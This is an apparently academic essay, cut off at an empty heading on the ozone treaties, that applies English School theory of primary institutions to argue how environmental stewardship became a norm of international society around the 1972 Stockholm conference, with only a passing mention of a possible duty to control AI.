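# Environmental stewardship as a deep norm of international society, and whether stewardship of AI could become one

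## What is a primary institution, and how is a new one recognised?

The English School is a tradition in the study of world politics that grew up in Britain after the Second World War. Its members hold that states form a society even though no government stands above them, because they recognise common rules, keep up common practices and expect one another to do the same. Hedley Bull made this argument in the tradition's best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), using "anarchical" to mean only that states have no ruler over them.

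Much English School writing concerns the practices that hold international society together, and whether new ones can emerge. Falkner, in *Environmentalism and Global International Society*, argues that one did within living memory, when states accepted care for the global environment as one of their basic duties. He dates this acceptance to the 1972 UN conference at Stockholm and its universal recognition to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. If he is right, states can take on a new basic duty within a generation, and we can reasonably ask whether they could take on another, such as keeping dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) under control. It is hard to judge either his claim or the prospects for an AI duty without knowing what English School writers mean by a basic norm, and how they distinguish a new one from a passing trend.

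### System, society and world society

English School writers describe world politics as an international system, an international society and a world society, which they think exist at the same time. An international system exists where states affect one another enough that each must take the others' power into account. Barry Buzan, a leading figure in reworking the School's theory this century, links this concept to Hobbes, Machiavelli and realism, the school of thought that centres on power politics, in a short account reproduced by E-International Relations. An international society exists where states have also built shared interests, and some shared identity, into common rules. Its intellectual ancestor is Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. World society covers individuals, movements, scientists, firms and the values they share across borders.

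A border crisis usually involves the international system, international society and world society at once. Two governments count each other's tanks, as states in a system do. They also summon each other's ambassadors and accuse each other of breaking a treaty, which makes sense only between members of a society. The doctors, relatives and campaigners who keep in touch across the border belong to world society.

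The scheme is not fully settled. Williams points out in *Structure, norms and normative theory in a re-defined English School* that Buzan's 2004 book dropped the international system altogether and gave world society a new meaning. In *Revisiting World Society*, Buzan later distinguished a normative sense (humankind as one great community), a political sense (non-state actors organised well enough to press governments) and an integrated sense, in which world society and the society of states merge. Falkner's account relies mostly on the political sense. He describes environmental stewardship as a norm that passed from world society to international society, with campaigners and scientists lobbying governments for it from the early 1900s, decades before governments took it up.

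The School is divided over how much states can share. Pluralists hold that states agree on little beyond basic rules for coexistence, and that it is unwise to ask more of them. Solidarists hold that states can share substantive values, such as human rights, and act on them together. Bull leaned towards pluralism. According to Falkner, he saw environmentalism as hostile to the state and thought it would make the states system obsolete if it succeeded. Falkner argues that the society of states absorbed environmentalism instead.

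### Bull's five institutions

Bull thought that states maintain their society through five institutions: the balance of power, in which states align so that none can dominate the rest; international law; diplomacy; war; and great power management, in which the strongest states claim special rights and accept special duties for keeping order. He included war because states had rules about who could wage it and for what, and because they used it to enforce other rules and to stop any one power from taking over.

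Bull defined an institution as "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals", and said that it need not involve an organisation or administrative machinery. The UN is therefore not an institution in his sense, but the habit of exchanging ambassadors is part of one.

Bull thought any society needs some limit on violence, some settled property and some confidence that people will keep their agreements. He called the rules that secure these things among states rules of coexistence, and he derived his five institutions from them. This explains why sovereignty is not among the five, an absence that puzzles many readers. Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, notes that Bull had already placed sovereignty among the rules that determine who the members of the society are. Buzan also notes that Bull gave no full definition of institutions,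 no criteria for including or excluding a practice, and no real account of how institutions arise and disappear.

### Primary and secondary institutions

Buzan's own contribution starts from a confusion over the word "institution". Regime theorists, a mostly American group who study how self-interested states cooperate, use it for treaties, organisations and negotiated sets of rules on particular matters such as fishing or arms control. English School writers mean something closer to what a sociologist means in calling marriage an institution. Buzan proposed to keep both meanings and label them. Secondary institutions are arrangements that states create, mostly deliberately, for a purpose. Primary institutions are fundamental and durable practices that evolved more than they were designed. They are also constitutive, meaning that they help to define who the actors are and what counts as legitimate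 conduct between them.

Primary institutions are constitutive in the way the rules of chess are. Without those rules there would be no chess, whereas a speed limit regulates driving, which people would do anyway. Buzan borrows another illustration from the philosopher John Searle. A wall physically keeps people out, but a row of markers does so only while everybody accepts that it marks a boundary. Paper money likewise has value because people agree that it does, and they renew the agreement each time they spend it. On this view, primary institutions exist by collective acceptance and last as long as states keep practising them.

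Diplomacy, for example, is much older than the treaty on embassies. Rulers exchanged messengers in antiquity, and Martin Wight, a founder of the English School, counted messengers, conferences and a diplomatic language among the institutions of premodern societies of states. Over the centuries the practice grew to include resident embassies and immunity for envoys. In 1961 states wrote much of it down in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Under the Convention, the host country's police may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, and the host may not arrest the ambassador, though it may declare him unwelcome and send him home. The drafters wrote in the preamble that peoples have recognised the status of envoys since ancient times, so they believed they were codifying something older.

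Diplomacy is the primary institution, and the Convention is a secondary one built on it. If states abandoned the Convention, they would still send ambassadors and mostly protect them, since sending and receiving envoys is part of being a state among states. But the Convention would have nothing left to regulate if states gave up diplomacy.

Falkner applies the same distinction to the environment. Scholars of global environmental politics mostly study secondary institutions one issue at a time, such as the regimes for climate, biodiversity or chemicals. Falkner asks whether a single norm underlies them all. A long list of environmental treaties is not enough to show that one does, because states could in principle sign them all for separate, selfish reasons.

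### How institutions begin and end

Nobody designed the set of primary institutions, and it changes over time. Dynastic succession is the clearest case of one that vanished. For centuries European rulers held territory much as families hold land. A marriage could move a province from one crown to another, and a disputed inheritance could start a continental war, as it did over Spain in 1701. Monarchs in several countries still pass the throne to their heirs, but no government now claims another country's territory by royal inheritance, and no other government would recognise such a claim.

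Nationalism is the principle that political authority properly comes from a people rather than a family. It became established internationally only in the nineteenth century and did much to displace dynastic succession. Buzan thinks it plainly meets the criteria for a primary institution, and he finds it odd that James Mayall, the English School author who wrote most about nationalism, left it off his own list.

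Other cases are less clear. Holsti, whose work on institutional change Buzan draws on, counts trade as a new institution and colonialism as one that has fallen out of use. He thinks war has decayed as an institution, since states now tend to treat it as a breakdown of their society. Falkner lists human rights among the norms that have struggled to build enough momentum to qualify as primary institutions.

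*Change in international order* (Friedner Parrat 2024) models how a primary institution arises and declines. First, a practice becomes linked to beliefs about what it is for, who may engage in it and how. It becomes a primary institution when states acknowledge it to one another through their actions and their representatives' statements. Modern states will probably then write it into a treaty or create an organisation for it, though the model doesn't require this. Decline begins when enough states withdraw their consent, either by acting against the practice or by ceasing to defend it, and any treaty or organisation then becomes outdated. The practice may continue without that consent, but each state that engages in it has to find its own excuse for doing so.

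Friedner Parrat's case is trusteeship, the idea that "civilised" powers ruled colonised peoples for those peoples' own good. It started as a British norm in the late eighteenth century, in arguments over the East India Company's misrule of India. The Company's right to govern came to depend on its serving the welfare of the governed. About a hundred years later, at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 and the Brussels conference of 1890, the colonial powers adopted trusteeship as a common account of what they were doing in Africa. Historians she cites think that the Belgian, Spanish and Portuguese delegates only paid the ideal lip service, but she counts it as an institution anyway because it shaped who could claim to rule whom and on what grounds. Trusteeship ended with decolonisation, from the 1950s, when states replaced the argument from inequality with one from equality.

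This history shows that hypocrisy does not disqualify a later norm from becoming a primary institution, since states can hold one another to a standard that few of them love. It also shows that primary institutions are not necessarily good, so showing that a norm has become one is not an argument in its favour.

### Tracing a new institution

Models of this kind describe an institution after its life cycle is complete. Recognising a new one is harder, so Falkner and Buzan (2017), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution of global international society*, developed a framework for doing so and tried it on the environment. They trace how environmentalism affected the normative order of international society, which secondary institutions states created around the norm, how these changes became embedded in the constitution and behaviour of states, and how the norm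 interacted with older primary institutions. They conclude that environmental stewardship is likely to last.

Falkner and Buzan use these four strands to follow one norm. Turned into a checklist for any candidate, the strands give a four-part test:

1. A stated norm. States declare a general duty that falls on all of them, and they present it as a duty and not as a convenience.
2. Secondary institutions built on it. States create treaties, organisations or regular conferences whose purpose makes sense only if the norm holds.
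3. Changes in how states are organised and behave. Governments set up ministries, pass laws and spend money because of the norm, and they do so even where no treaty clause compels them.
4. Adjustment between the new norm and older primary institutions. Sovereignty, law, the market or great power management come to mean something slightly different, and the new norm bends to fit them too.

Nationalism easily qualifies as a primary institution. As it spread, sovereignty passed from princes to peoples, and governments reorganised themselves around national schooling, conscription and citizenship. States affirmed the self-determination of peoples in the UN Charter and set up bodies and procedures for decolonisation on that basis.

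The four parts differ in how much they prove. Declarations are easy to make. Treaties demand more, but two states can sign a fisheries agreement merely to divide the catch, which requires only sovereignty and self-interest. States have issued declarations on human rights, signed covenants and set up courts, yet Falkner still does not count human rights as a primary institution. The stronger evidence is therefore change in states themselves and adjustment between the new institution and older ones. Adjustment is perhaps the strongest evidence, because words alone do not change sovereignty. Falkner allows for change in both directions, and studies how environmentalism itself changed through its engagement with the society of states.

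Nobody has set thresholds for how many states must reorganise, or how far sovereignty must give way, before a candidate passes the test. The test also doesn't measure results, so a norm could pass all four parts while the thing it protects gets worse.

### Wilson's objection

The missing thresholds are one example of a broader criticism. Wilson (2012) points out in *The English School meets the Chicago School* that English School scholars call primary institutions their core idea but have never agreed on what the institutions are. Their lists range from three institutions to 26. Wight drew up several lists that do not match, and Bull, in one of his last works, replaced war with international organisations without giving a reason. Wilson finds that diplomacy is the only institution on which all the classic authors agree, though they disagree about how basic it is.

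| Author | Institutions named |
|---|---|
| Wight, in one of his lists | diplomacy, alliances, guarantees, war, neutrality |
| Bull (1977) | balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, great power management |
| Alan James (1978) | diplomacy, international law, sovereignty |
| Holsti (2004) | sovereignty, territoriality, basic rules of international law, diplomacy, trade, colonialism, war |
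| Buzan (2004), in part | sovereignty, nationalism, the market, equality of peoples, environmental stewardship |

Accounts of primary institutions differ partly because they describe different periods and define the term more or less broadly. Friedner Parrat reports Tonny Brems Knudsen's distinction between a narrow set of practices without which there would be no international society and a broad set that defines meaningful or legitimate dealings within it. Environmental stewardship can belong only to the broad set, because international society existed for centuries without it.

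Wilson does not think better definitions will solve the remaining problems, because the lists have kept multiplying even as definitions have become tighter since Bull. He says the definitions are stipulative, meaning that a scholar makes one up from the theoretical literature, without asking what the words mean to professional diplomats, and then applies it at his own discretion. He asks why the market should count and not capitalism. He also asks why, if environmental stewardship qualifies, international peace and security or sustainable development should not, since they too are established aspirations that have produced rules, practices and organisations. Laust Schouenborg, in *A New Institutionalism* (2010), proposed five functional categories meant to hold every institution that English School authors have named. Wilson replies that sorting the lists is no use until somebody has checked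 which entries exist.

The four-part test, which came five years after Wilson wrote, can answer part of this. A candidate that offers only aspirations, rules and organisations meets the criteria of a stated norm and secondary institutions, but there must still be evidence that it has changed states and older institutions. The observer has to judge whether it has, and the environmental case shows how much that judgement matters. Falkner (2012), in *Global environmentalism and the greening of international society*, wrote that a primary institution of environmental responsibility "is emerging". In the later book he says that states accepted it in the 1970s. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since states may accept a norm long before it settles, but they could lead readers to date its formation some forty years apart.

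Wilson's remedy is to ask practitioners, using grounded theory. In this method, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in the 1960s, the researcher builds a theory from what participants say instead of testing one brought from outside. Researchers would hold loosely structured interviews with diplomats and international officials, label segments of what they hear, write notes on the patterns, gather more material where the evidence for a pattern is thin, and draft the theory last. Wilson allows that practitioners might not recognise primary institutions at all and might see the world in terms of treaties and organisations. The article is a proposal and contains no such interviews. Wilson also admits that the method can reach past societies only through documents, that it costs money, and that diplomats routinely say different things to different audiences.

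The strength of Wilson's objection depends on whether an institution can exist without its participants recognising it. Buzan's own analogy with money supports Wilson. If institutions exist by collective acceptance, then the evidence for them is what participants accept, and a scholar's definition is at best a guess about that. But people follow the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules, and a diplomat may reason within sovereignty for a whole career and never call it an institution. Wilson partly accepts this, since he lets researchers use abstract terms as long as practitioners could understand them.

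A workable compromise is to keep the four-part test and judge each part by what governments say when the norm is inconvenient. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), finding that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Such excuses are good evidence that a norm has taken hold, while a government's failure to offer any justification is evidence that it has not.

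### When treaties change the norm

Kilian Spandler argues in *The political international society* (2014) that the English School has treated regimes and international organisations as mere materialisations of primary institutions and seldom studied them in their own right. In his model, primary institutions shape how states design organisations, and what states then do inside those organisations can change the primary institutions.

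Part of the mechanism, as Friedner Parrat describes it, is that a practice becomes more sharply defined once states put it into a treaty, because the text sets out what the practice includes and who may take part. The practice keeps evolving, but the treaty is difficult to reopen, so the two may come into open conflict. The embassy case shows how a treaty can change an old custom. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and their government backed them, the United States took Iran to the International Court of Justice and argued largely from the articles of the 1961 Convention. States now argue about diplomacy by citing those articles. Falkner finds the same two-way influence between rules and norms in his own field. *The Globalisation of Environmental Stewardship*, a chapter of his book, reviews how the making of environmental rules both reinforced and reinterpreted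 the underlying norm.

The four-part test counts secondary institutions as evidence that a norm already exists, but if Spandler is right, they also help to create it. States may build a treaty on a weak norm and strengthen the norm by using the treaty. A government may also set up a new ministry only because a convention requires an office to submit its reports, without any change in conviction. The order of events therefore matters as much as the number of secondary institutions, and for any candidate it is worth checking whether governments reorganised themselves before a treaty required it.

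## How did environmental protection become a duty of states by 1972?

Sweden opened an environmental protection agency in 1967 and the United States opened one in 1970, before any international agreement called for them. States first declared a general duty to protect the environment in June 1972, at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm. This order of events fits Falkner's account, in which voters and governments in the richest countries accepted the norm before states recognised it as a duty towards one another.

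Falkner also argues that the impulse came from domestic politics, that powerful states had to lead, and that states were not trying to save an international order in danger of collapse. The record supports the first and third claims fairly well. The claim about powerful states needs amending, because Sweden, a smaller state, put the environment on the UN's agenda.

### Early attempts

The first international agreements on nature mostly concerned hunting and shared resources. In 1900 the European governments with African colonies agreed on a convention to preserve wild animals, birds and fish there, largely because colonial officials worried about the supply of game. Kaiser and Meyer note in *International Organizations and Environmental Protection in the Global Twentieth Century* that the convention never entered into force because too few governments ratified it. A replacement followed in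 1933.

In a 1910 speech, the Swiss naturalist Paul Sarasin called for the protection of nature across the whole world. The Swiss government sent copies of the speech with its invitations to a conference in Bern in November 1913. Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Italy and the United States all sent delegations, according to *Weltnaturschutz* (Kupper, 2022). The conference founded a Consultative Commission for the International Protection of Nature, but nine months later most of these powers were at war with one another, and the commission never became active.

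The war explains why the commission failed, but not why nothing replaced it in the following decades. Aloni's *The League of Nations and the Protection of the Environment* describes the League's work on whaling, pollution, deforestation and rural hygiene, but the League never declared a general duty to protect nature. Falkner's 2021 chapter *The Origins of Global Environmentalism* counts the League years among the failed attempts to create an international environmental agenda. The UN Charter of 1945 covers peace, human rights, and economic and social cooperation, but does not mention the environment.

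Falkner's main explanation is that the early movement, made up of naturalists, officials and hunters, had no mass support. At a conference in Paris between the wars, the zoologist Michał Siedlecki, who led the Polish delegation, told his audience that the true basis of their efforts was science, which belonged to all nations. This was a good argument for scientists to cooperate, but governments could ignore it without losing votes.

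The history of the late 1940s supports Falkner here. In 1948 two American books, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, warned that people were destroying the resources they depended on. Governments acted on this warning some twenty years later.

Kaiser and Meyer suggest a further reason, which is that the broad modern notion of "the environment" did not exist until the late 1960s. Before then, the press and the public treated dirty air, polluted rivers and vanishing wildlife as separate problems, and states could hardly accept a duty to protect something they had no common name for. The missing concept was probably linked to the lack of mass support, since the new concept let anglers, city dwellers and people afraid of pesticides see themselves as one movement.

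### The mass movement and new domestic law

In December 1952 a week of coal smog killed thousands of people in London. Parliament responded with a Clean Air Act four years later, but treated smoke as a public health problem, and no wider movement followed. People reacted differently to the disasters of the late 1960s. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off Cornwall in March 1967, and an offshore well fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara, California, in early 1969. By then many people had read Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), about the effects of pesticides such as DDT, and the bestsellers that followed it, and could see each spill as part of a larger pattern of environmental damage.

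Falkner (2021), in *The Emergence of Environmental Stewardship as a Primary Institution*, argues that this "environmental revolution" turned an elite concern into a mass movement that affected elections. By his account, between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s leading industrial countries made environmental protection first a comprehensive duty of the state at home and soon afterwards a responsibility of international society.

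The United States shows how the electoral pressure worked. Richard Nixon had little personal interest in the environment, but Edmund Muskie, a senator whom many expected to run against him in 1972, had built his reputation on fighting pollution. On 1 January 1970 Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental effects of any major action before taking it. About 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day that April. The Senate passed a strict Clean Air Act 73 to 0 in September, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened in December. When Nixon vetoed a clean water bill in October 1972 because of its cost, Congress overrode the veto within a day or so.

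The 1970 policy act also required federal agencies to recognise the "worldwide and long-range" character of environmental problems and, where consistent with foreign policy, to support international cooperation on them. Congress thus wrote an early version of the international duty into domestic law two years before the Stockholm conference.

Kaiser and Meyer list nine other governments that created environment ministries from 1970 to 1973, among them Britain, France, Canada, Australia and East Germany. Japan set up an agency in 1971. No treaty required these changes, and Britain, France and Canada had their ministries before the Stockholm conference met. By the four-part test, these are changes in how states are organised that the secondary institutions cannot have caused.

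### Sweden's proposal

The idea of a UN conference on the human environment came from Inga Thorsson, a Swedish politician who became director of the UN's social development division in 1967. The UN was then considering a fourth conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and Thorsson suggested to Philippe de Seynes, a senior UN official, that an environmental conference could take its place. De Seynes doubted that the world needed another nuclear conference, so he liked the idea. *The Swedish UN Initiative* (Sörlin and Paglia, 2024) traces what happened next from diplomatic archives and interviews with participants.

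Sweden's diplomats made the proposal just as the Swedish public became alarmed about the environment. On 24 October 1967 Svante Odén, a soil chemist, published an article in the country's largest daily newspaper. Using twenty years of measurements from stations across Europe, he argued that rain was becoming more acid and damaging Swedish lakes and soils, and that the cause was sulphur from coal and oil burned in Britain and on the continent. He called this "an insidious chemical warfare among the nations of Europe". In the same month the biochemist Hans Palmstierna published *Plunder, Famine, Poisoning*, a short book that blamed industrial society for exhausting and contaminating the planet. It became a bestseller, and study circles across Sweden discussed it.

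Palmstierna's argument then went from bookshops to the General Assembly in about a year. In April 1968 the Foreign Ministry assigned him to write a memorandum on the state of the global environment. Sverker Åström, Sweden's UN ambassador, drew on it for his speeches to the UN's Economic and Social Council that summer and to the General Assembly on 3 December. The Assembly then unanimously adopted Resolution 2398, written by a young diplomat in Åström's mission, to convene the conference. This was a very direct transfer from world society to international society, since a campaigning scientist's case lay behind a resolution that every member state accepted.

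Sörlin and Paglia also record a dispute over whether acid rain prompted Sweden's initiative. The political scientist John McCormick has suggested that it did, but some of the people involved deny a direct link. Åström left acid rain out of his December speech because the science was still uncertain.

### The quarrel between rich and poor countries

Every member state had agreed to hold a conference, but they disagreed about its purpose. Some developing countries suspected that rich countries, having industrialised by polluting, might now use pollution as a reason to limit everyone else's growth. Brazil was the most outspoken of them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which warned of disaster if growth continued unchecked. Swedish officials feared that poor countries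 would boycott the conference. In 1970 they sent a systems analyst to Brazil to help with its national report and to persuade its officials that environmental protection and development were compatible.

Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman who had run his country's aid agency, became the conference's secretary-general that year and spent much of his time lobbying developing countries. He and the British economist Barbara Ward brought leading development economists together in New York in 1970 and at Founex, a Swiss resort town, in 1971.

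The Founex report gave poor countries a reason to take part. It argued that rich countries' environmental problems come from the way they developed, while the worst problems of poor countries, such as foul water, bad housing, malnutrition and disease, come from a lack of development, so development was the main cure for them. The report admitted that industry would eventually bring poor countries the same problems that rich countries had, and said governments should therefore consider the environment when planning their economies. It also addressed fears that rich countries would use environmental standards to keep out poor countries' exports and would cut other aid to pay for environmental projects.

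This moved the argument from whether poor countries should choose growth or nature to who should pay for protecting both, but did not end it. Sörlin and Paglia (2024), in *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, say that Strong's diplomacy eased developing countries' grievances without removing them, and they date a lasting polarisation in environmental diplomacy to these years of preparation. But the boycott by poor countries did not happen.

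### The Stockholm conference

More than 1,200 delegates from 113 countries met in Stockholm from 5 to 16 June 1972. The Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away because of a dispute over the participation of East Germany, which was not yet a UN member. The dispute was about recognition and had little to do with the environment. East Germany created an environment ministry around that time, and Soviet scientists had met Swedish colleagues in 1971 to discuss pollution in the Baltic Sea.

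Over 400 non-governmental organisations also came, many of them to a parallel Environment Forum that the Swedish government helped arrange. Ward and the anthropologist Margaret Mead carried messages between the forum and the official conference. Ward had also written the conference's unofficial report, *Only One Earth*, with the microbiologist René Dubos, after collecting contributions from 152 experts in 58 countries. World society was thus represented, although only governments could vote.

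Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, opened the conference by blaming industrial countries for most of the damage so far, and accused the United States of "ecocide" in Vietnam. Indira Gandhi of India, the only foreign head of government to attend, gave the most celebrated speech. She said India did not wish to impoverish the environment further but could not forget the poverty of its people, and asked, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?"

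Diplomats had nearly finished the conference declaration by early 1972. Then China, which had recently taken over the Chinese seat at the UN from Taiwan, objected to its wording on population and on weapons of mass destruction. Negotiations ran until the last hours. The conference adopted the declaration by acclamation on 16 June, and China did not take part in the decision.

Falkner's case rests on a sentence in the preamble to the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which calls the protection and improvement of the human environment the urgent desire of the world's peoples and "the duty of all Governments". This duty applies to every government, rich or poor, and does not depend on a treaty or on reciprocity. But the sentence sets no standard that a government could fail to meet, and the first of the declaration's 26 principles places the responsibility to protect the environment on "man" without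 mentioning states.

Principle 21 comes closer to a rule. It confirms that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. It also makes them responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. This responsibility covers private firms on a state's territory as well as its own factories.

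Part of Principle 21 was old law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms and forests in Washington State. That ruling protected one state from its neighbour, but Principle 21 also protects the open ocean, where there is no neighbour to complain. This extension is hard to explain by the older rules of coexistence and is among the better evidence that states had accepted a new duty.

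Sörlin and Paglia find that the declaration put development and sovereignty, especially over natural resources, ahead of environmental concerns throughout. The preamble repeats the Founex argument that underdevelopment causes most environmental problems in developing countries. One draft principle would have obliged states to inform their neighbours about projects that might harm them. Brazil, which was in a dispute with Argentina over dams on a shared river, opposed it, and the delegates left it out. The declaration was not a treaty, and Principle 22 left the law on liability and compensation for later.

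Falkner acknowledges the deep divisions at Stockholm over how to interpret the norm, but he still calls the conference the equivalent of a "constitutional moment". His reading is defensible because developing countries, in disputing who had caused the damage, who should pay and how much weight development should have, accepted that governments had a duty of some kind. They could have argued instead that the environment was each state's own business.

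### The founding of UNEP

The conference also adopted an action plan of 109 recommendations, 23 of them on environmental monitoring. When Åström argued for a conference in 1968, he had told the General Assembly that he did not expect it to lead to new institutions, partly to calm existing UN bodies that regarded the subject as theirs. But on 15 December 1972, the Assembly created the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), with Strong as its first head.

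Developing countries gained from the arrangements. African, Asian and Latin American states received 39 of the 58 seats on UNEP's governing council. The United States wanted the headquarters in Vienna, but Kenya's diplomats won it for Nairobi. Poor countries that had feared the subject now held a majority in the organisation, and so had a reason to keep it going.

### Domestic politics

Falkner's claim that the norm arose in domestic politics fits Sweden and the United States, where public alarm and new agencies preceded the diplomacy. But national movements were also shaped by events abroad. *Silent Spring* made a strong impression in Sweden after its translation in 1963, and the acid rain that angered Swedes came from pollution in other countries. In *Global Environmental Responsibility in International Society* (2020), Falkner also credits a transnational alliance of environmentalists,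 scientists and officials.

The claim works less well for the many countries at Stockholm that had no mass environmental movement, and in some of them the international process came first. At Sweden's prompting, the UN secretariat had asked governments to write national environmental reports, with instructions designed to make them consult their own scientists. More than eighty wrote one. Several developing countries had weak or no links between government and environmental researchers, so preparing for Stockholm began to build what the American and Swedish movements had already won from their governments.

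### Leadership by powerful states

Falkner names the United States as a critical leader, but Sweden proposed the conference and ran the preparations until Strong took over in 1970. France and the United Kingdom, both permanent members of the Security Council, were the first governments to question the need for a conference. In *The Stockholm Story*, Sörlin and Paglia attribute Sweden's unusual role to its strong popular movements, widespread social trust and respect for research, which have little to do with power.

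The United States also had other forums for environmental issues. In 1969 Nixon persuaded NATO, the Western military alliance, to set up a committee on the problems of modern society, including pollution. *Before UNEP* (Borowy, 2019) describes NATO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (a club of mostly rich economies) and the UN's regional commission for Europe as rivals for the leading role on the environment before 1972. If powerful states alone had decided where to address the environment, they might well have chosen a Western organisation, and it would have been much harder to declare environmental protection a duty of all governments.

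The United States also gave other governments a model with its new environmental laws and agency, and in early 1972 Nixon proposed a voluntary UN environment fund of $100 million over five years and offered to pay up to $40 million of it. A more accurate version of Falkner's claim is that a small state started the process, and that rich and powerful states made it credible by changing their own laws and paying part of the cost. The norm did not need the support of all the great powers, since the Soviet Union was absent when it was adopted and China declined to join the acclamation.

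### No failing order to repair

Falkner's third claim is that states did not, at least at first, accept environmental care to steady the balance of power or prevent international order from collapsing. The timing supports him, since relations between the superpowers were improving in 1972. No government argued that the society of states would break down without a declaration on the environment. The speeches and reports focused on health, poverty and human survival, and the pressure came from citizens who had begun to expect the state to provide clean air and water.

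States did have practical reasons to cooperate. Kaiser and Meyer point to an evident need for coordination across borders, since a country cannot clean a river while its upstream neighbour pollutes it. Sweden could not stop acid rain by itself. This need is narrower than the one Falkner rules out. Governments could have met it with agreements between neighbours, as they had long done over fisheries and rivers. These agreements would not have required a government to care for its own forests, or for an ocean that belonged to nobody.

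## How did the norm spread after 1972, and what did it change?

After the Stockholm conference, governments had a declared duty to protect the environment, but few had a ministry to carry it out, and many developing countries still suspected that environmental protection was a rich countries' project. Twenty years later, 172 governments met at Rio de Janeiro and reaffirmed the duty, and 108 of them sent their head of state or government. This spread is easy to document, but it is harder to show that the norm caused it or that older institutions changed in response. Institutional change is the most demanding part of the four-part test.

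### Counting the treaties

The fullest record of environmental treaties is the International Environmental Agreements Database, which Ronald Mitchell started at the University of Oregon in 2002 and Université Laval in Quebec now runs. According to the IEA Database Project's *IEA Database Version Release Notes*, it held 1,275 multilateral and 1,598 bilateral agreements in late January 2017. About two weeks later the bilateral count had risen to 2,108 because two researchers in Geneva had found another 510. Increases between editions therefore often come from more thorough searching rather than newly signed agreements. *What We Know (and Could Know) about International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) puts the total above 3,000. Noémie Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, gives about 3,600 and says every UN member has signed at least one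 agreement.

The treaty dates do not fit Falkner's chronology neatly. *Trends in environmental treaty-making* (2019), on the legal history blog Environment, Law, and History, describes the database's own graph, which includes protocols and amendments. States concluded more than three times as many agreements in the 1950s as in the 1940s, long before Stockholm. The number peaked in the mid-1990s and then fell.

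The early jump is less awkward given what the treaties covered. The database includes any agreement with a main purpose of managing human effects on nature, so an agreement on fishing quotas counts as much as a climate treaty. At the end of the Second World War, Canada had about twenty environmental agreements, 17 of them with the United States, on fish stocks, fresh water and the conservation of species. St-Pierre and Morin (2025) found in *Les accords environnementaux du Canada* that later agreements increasingly dealt with energy, air pollution and waste, and that Canada signed more of them with distant countries. The norm explains little about the older deals between neighbours, but it better explains global agreements on matters such as the ozone layer.

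The IEA Database Project's *Research notes* describe a worldwide decline in treaty-making that began more than a decade ago. Canada, for example, signed 40 agreements between 1975 and 1984 but only about a dozen between 2015 and 2024. Treaty-making has declined partly because states now do much of their rule-making inside existing treaties. In fisheries, amendments per agreement fell by 92% between the 1950s and the 2010s, while decisions by the treaty bodies rose by 42%. Olivier and Morin's *Climate Mainstreaming in Environmental Treaties* (2025) counts 19,457 regulatory decisions since 1945 under 379 treaties that are not mainly about climate. These decisions are easier to reach than treaties, but usually less binding. States also find new global treaties hard to conclude, as the collapse of the plastics negotiations in August 2025 showed.

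### Ministries and laws

Governments in Sweden, the United States and elsewhere set up environmental agencies before Stockholm, under pressure from their own citizens. Most countries that followed had no comparable mass movement. Sociologists working with John Meyer at Stanford University tried to explain why these countries acted anyway.

*The Structuring of a World Environmental Regime* (Meyer, Frank and colleagues, 1997) traced the growth of international environmental associations, treaties and intergovernmental organisations from 1870 to 1990. It concluded that states and economic interests came late to the subject, so the interests of the most powerful actors cannot easily explain this growth.

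In *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000) proposed that individual governments protect nature by copying a model of what a modern state does, drawn up jointly by scientists, campaigners and international organisations. The usual domestic explanation was that a country protects nature once it has damaged enough of it or can afford to. They tested their proposal on national parks, local chapters of international environmental associations, memberships of intergovernmental environmental organisations, laws requiring environmental impact assessments, and environment ministries.

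The world had roughly 40 national parks in 1900 and nearly 7,000 in 1990. Nixon signed the first impact assessment law in 1970, and by 1990 more than 50 countries had one. By the mid-1990s, more than 100 countries had an environment ministry.

Event history analysis suits steps that a country takes once, such as founding a ministry. Researchers use it to estimate how likely a country that has not yet taken the step is to take it in a given year, and how that chance varies with conditions at home and abroad. Frank and his co-authors found that countries became more likely to act as the international consensus on state responsibility strengthened. The effect was larger in countries with more scientific and other bodies linked to the outside world, and it remained when the researchers controlled for pollution and wealth.

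This supports Falkner's view that international society had acquired a norm. But in any one year the international consensus is equally strong for every country, so the statistics cannot easily separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same decades. Money is an obvious alternative explanation. Around 1990 the World Bank began to require impact assessments for the projects it financed and environmental action plans from its poorest borrowers, and a finance minister could comply just to get the funding.

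The sociologist Frederick Buttel objected in 2000 that environmental ministries and laws may be largely symbolic. Hironaka later answered him in *Greening the Globe* by examining environmental outcomes as well as policies. She accepts that international institutions rarely have the power to impose change, but compares their influence to a swarm of bees, because many small pressures add up. These institutions set agendas, support local people who already want environmental protection, and spread new ideas of what is normal. Even a ministry created for show may hire biologists who want to do their jobs.

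Aklin and Urpelainen, in *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries* (2014), studied how domestic and international pressures interact instead of treating them as competing explanations. That is probably the right approach, since governments created the early ministries more in response to voters and the later ones more in imitation of other states. The later ministries are therefore weaker evidence of conviction, but they show that governments had come to think a respectable state should have an environmental ministry.

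### The ozone treaties

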